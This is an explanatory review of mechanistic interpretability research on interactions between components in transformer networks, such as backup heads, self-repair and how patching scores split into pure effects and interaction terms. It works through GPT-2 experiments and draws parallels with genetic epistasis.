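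The units' contributions changed along nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure would contribute a constant amount and then suddenly more. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were "counterweights", which oppose the correct answer more strongly as the main signal gets stronger. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like repair. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two settings in between, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model.

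On this account, self-repair is a fixed interaction between components, much like that between the two enzymes in the pigment example. The evidence is limited to one kind of judgement and to units that Ahmad and colleagues had selected for their connection to words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same pattern. Gong and colleagues call the backup heads "dormant", but they measured those heads adding 0.57 to the margin even in the intact network.

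Ahmad and colleagues also explain why different ablations can produce different amounts of apparent repair. The component with activations of 10 and 8 has a neutral value of 9. A false statement puts it 1 unit below neutral, while zero ablation puts it 9 units below. Zero ablation on a true statement therefore removes the signal and also pushes the component nine times as far in the "false" direction as a false statement would.

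### Splitting a patching score

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the patching score of a single component already includes an interaction. The usual procedure starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted one. In the main version of the name task, the corrupted prompt has new names, none repeated. The researcher runs the network on the clean prompt, replaces one component's output with its value on the corrupted prompt, and records how much the margin falls.

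The score therefore depends on two things, the component's own output and everything that reaches the later layers by another route. In a transformer there is always another route, because the residual stream carries information past every component. If each of the two can be clean or corrupted, there are four possible runs:

| | Other routes corrupted | Other routes clean |
|---|---|---|
| **Component corrupted** | Y₀₀ | Y₀₁ |
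| **Component clean** | Y₁₀ | Y₁₁ |

The usual patching score is Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, the effect of the component when everything else is clean. We can also start with the corrupted prompt and insert the component's clean output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the result the *pure indirect effect*, Y₁₀ − Y₀₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

patching score − pure effect = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ − Y₁₀ + Y₀₀.

The right-hand side is the interaction term from the pigment table. The patching score corresponds to the effect of A in plants with B, the pure effect to the effect of A in plants without B, and

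patching score = pure effect + interaction.

In GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) has a pure effect of 2.575 logits, the largest of any head. Its interaction is −2.281, so its patching score is only 0.294. The head can raise the margin a lot when nothing else supplies the correct name, but removing it lowers the margin only slightly when the rest of the network is working.

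### When the interaction is small

The size of the interaction depends on how far the two prompts are apart and how sharply the later layers curve. Let z be the residual stream in the corrupted run, at the point where the component writes to it. Replacing the component's output with its clean value changes the stream by m, and making the other routes clean changes it by r. If f is the margin that the later layers produce from the stream,

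interaction = f(z + m + r) − f(z + m) − f(z + r) + f(z).

If m, r and z are single numbers and f(z) = z², this works out to 2mr. For the general case, define g(s, t) = f(z + sm + tr), so that the four runs are the corners where s and t are 0 or 1. The effect of the component is the integral of ∂g/∂s as s goes from 0 to 1. The interaction is the difference between this effect at t = 1 and at t = 0, which is the integral of the derivative with respect to t:

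interaction = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt = mᵀHr.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ (length of m) × (length of r) × (greatest curvature of f in that region).

The interaction is zero if either the component or the set of other routes stays the same between prompts. It is also zero if f is *affine* (a linear function plus a constant) in the region between the runs, no matter how far apart the prompts are.

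The experiments support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in GPT-2 small by patching score and again by pure effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 in a grammar task where one word changed between singular and plural. In the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it replaced all the names. It fell to 0.15 for the name task in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 for a task about completing a range of years in GPT-2 XL, where the two rankings were almost unrelated.

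### Two rankings with different mistakes

It might seem better to subtract the interaction and rank components by their pure effects. But a pure effect has its own blind spot. These are five heads from the name task, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets:

| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
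| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

L9H6 copies the correct name but ranks near the bottom by patching score. L8H6 ranks near the bottom by pure effect, although removing it from the intact network does more damage than removing any other head. L8H6 passes on information about the repeated name, which is useless in a corrupted run because the other heads have no repeated name to process. All nine heads that detect the repetition rank in the top 26 by patching score, but only one does by pure effect.

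If either of two components is enough on its own, each has a patching score of 0 and a pure effect of 1. These values are reversed if both components are necessary, as in the pigment example. Neither measure detects both patterns, so measuring the interaction adds information.

But a head's overall interaction with the other components doesn't show which ones it interacts with. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers, and all four have negative interactions, as expected of redundant components. Yet when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the effects of three of those four barely changed. The effect of another backup, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its overall interaction was only −0.07. L11H2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

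Interactions between groups of heads can be even larger. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75 logits on average, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads' outputs had a smaller effect than replacing only the circuit's on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the preference by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact but lowered it by about 1.1 when the circuit was corrupted, an interaction of −2.52 logits.

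Researchers often check a circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. That test would have shown the loss of 1.44 logits here, but not that the same heads work against the correct answer when the circuit is missing.

### How many combinations to test

Measuring the interaction between two components takes four runs, one for each combination of intact and removed components. In the task about years, GPT-2 small should continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the margin by 0.374, removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216.

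A *full factorial design* tests every combination of components, so it needs 2ⁿ runs for n components. Three components need eight runs, which give three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. A full design is infeasible for 144 heads. Measuring every pair from the intact network takes 1 + 144 + 10,296 = 10,441 runs, and adding every triple raises the total to 497,785. Each run also has to cover many prompts.

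*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tested eight triples of features in a model of gene activity by removing all seven possible combinations of one, two or three features from each triple. Removing features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects, and the gap widened from pairs to triples. The paper calls this redundancy, but backup heads show the opposite pattern, in which removing a head and its backup together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Steps in a single pathway would also give smaller joint effects, because once one step fails, losing another makes little difference.

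Gong and colleagues reduce the number of runs by starting with a group of components already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each other head twice, once with the group present and once without it, which takes two runs per head and two reference runs. For the three name movers and 141 other heads, that is 284 runs. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the group, including three-way and four-way ones. If the group has two members, s and t, the change for head u is

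I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t),

where I is an interaction term in damage. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this sum, so a change of zero does not rule them out.

Ranking heads by how much their effects grew picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. This comparison somewhat favours Gong and colleagues' method, because Wang and colleagues first identified the backups by removing the name movers. On several other mechanisms, the method's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on a single component in the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

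### Predicting combinations nobody has tested

Grouping similar components makes a factorial design practical. The three name movers, eight backups and two negative name movers give 8,192 combinations if each head is treated separately, but only eight if each type is treated as a group. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) measured the interactions between these groups, then tested whether they helped predict the results of new combinations.

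On one prompt template, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, so the interaction was larger than the two separate effects combined. Over eight variations of the prompt, the interaction between name movers and negative name movers was even larger. Removing the negative name movers alone raised the margin by 2.270, and removing the name movers alone lowered it by 0.304. If these effects were additive, removing both would have raised the margin by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136 because, without the name movers, there was little copying left for the negative name movers to suppress.

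Erramilli then measured 240 combinations in which some heads from each group were missing, and fitted models to part of the data. These are the shares of variance that the models explained in the combinations left out:

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Separate effect for each group | 75.2% |
| Plus name movers × backups | 77.4% |
| Plus name movers × negative name movers | 88.7% |
| Plus all three pairwise interactions | 90.7% |

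The interaction with the backups more than doubled the damage when both groups were completely missing, but it added only two percentage points to the variance explained. The first result reflects functional epistasis, and the second reflects statistical epistasis. Most of the tested combinations left enough heads in at least one group, so the network was seldom in the state where the backups mattered most.

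The prediction test used only one prompt template and one kind of ablation. It also relied on groups of heads that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Heads in the same group do not always act alike, as L11H2 shows, so a group's total effect can hide opposing effects from individual heads.

When no groups are known, a researcher can remove many components at random in each run and look for a few large interactions that explain the results, as *SPEX* does for words. Erramilli tried this on an artificial system with 64 components, where only four of the 2,080 possible single and pairwise effects were real. Between 64 and 72 runs were enough to find the interacting pairs and accurately predict the results of new combinations. But the method would need many more runs if interactions were common.

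The interactions also depend on what a researcher treats as a component. Erramilli built small transformers that detect the letter A followed by the letter B. For the same computation, an additive model predicts the output perfectly if one of the components is the finished detector. If the components are instead "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model explains only about half the variance in the detector, and adding their product restores a perfect fit.

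### What human geneticists cannot do

A researcher can run a network on the same prompt four times, once for each combination of two components present or missing. The runs start out identical in every other way, so comparing them gives the exact interaction for that prompt. Yeast and monkeyflower researchers can come close to this by breeding the genotypes they need.

Human geneticists have to use the combinations of genetic variants that people happen to carry. *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) notes that computer searches of patients' genotypes usually stop at sets of two to four loci because the number of sets grows so quickly. Faster computers can test more sets, but they can't provide data on combinations that nobody in the sample carries.

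Being able to create any combination can also mislead network researchers. One of Erramilli's small transformers used one number for "true" and another for "false". When both were set to zero, predictions of its output were less accurate than always guessing the average. The two numbers are never both zero when the transformer runs normally, so the result is not evidence that they are harmful. A yeast double knockout at least has to grow without both genes, whereas an ablated network was not trained without the ablated components.

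### When testing one component at a time is enough

Single-component tests take much less compute than factorial designs and are often good enough. If two prompts differ in one word, as in the grammar task, the interactions are small and the ranking hardly depends on the direction of patching. Self-repair is also usually incomplete, and McGrath and colleagues point out that ablation therefore still has a measurable effect.

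Later layers can also be close enough to affine that interactions don't matter. Erramilli pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in eight directions related to harmful requests, in many combinations, and measured how strongly the model favoured refusing. An additive model explained 98.3% of the variance on new combinations and prompts. Adding all 28 pairwise interactions raised this only to 98.4%, and the average error did not improve. The final test used pushes of a strength between two used for fitting, so stronger pushes might still interact.

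It is hard to know in advance whether the later layers are close enough to affine. Khemais derived a limit on how strongly an attention layer's output can respond to a small change in one token, and found no violations at 12 places in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. But extending such limits through many layers may make them too loose to be useful. Tests on artificial networks can also understate how much components interact in trained ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small programs that others had compiled into transformers for testing interpretability methods, and 99 of them had no measurable interactions. The compiler stores each variable separately, unlike ordinary training.

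Patching between very similar prompts can also miss relevant heads. When the corrupted prompt only swaps "Mary" and "John", one name is still repeated, so the heads that detect repetition do almost the same thing on both prompts. Their interactions nearly vanish, but so do their patching scores, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26.

Researchers can check how much interactions matter for their own prompts by patching each component in both directions and comparing its two scores. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 290 runs per prompt pair, while testing every pair of heads takes 10,441. A large difference between a head's two scores shows that its effect depends on the rest of the network, but finding which other components are involved still requires removing components together.
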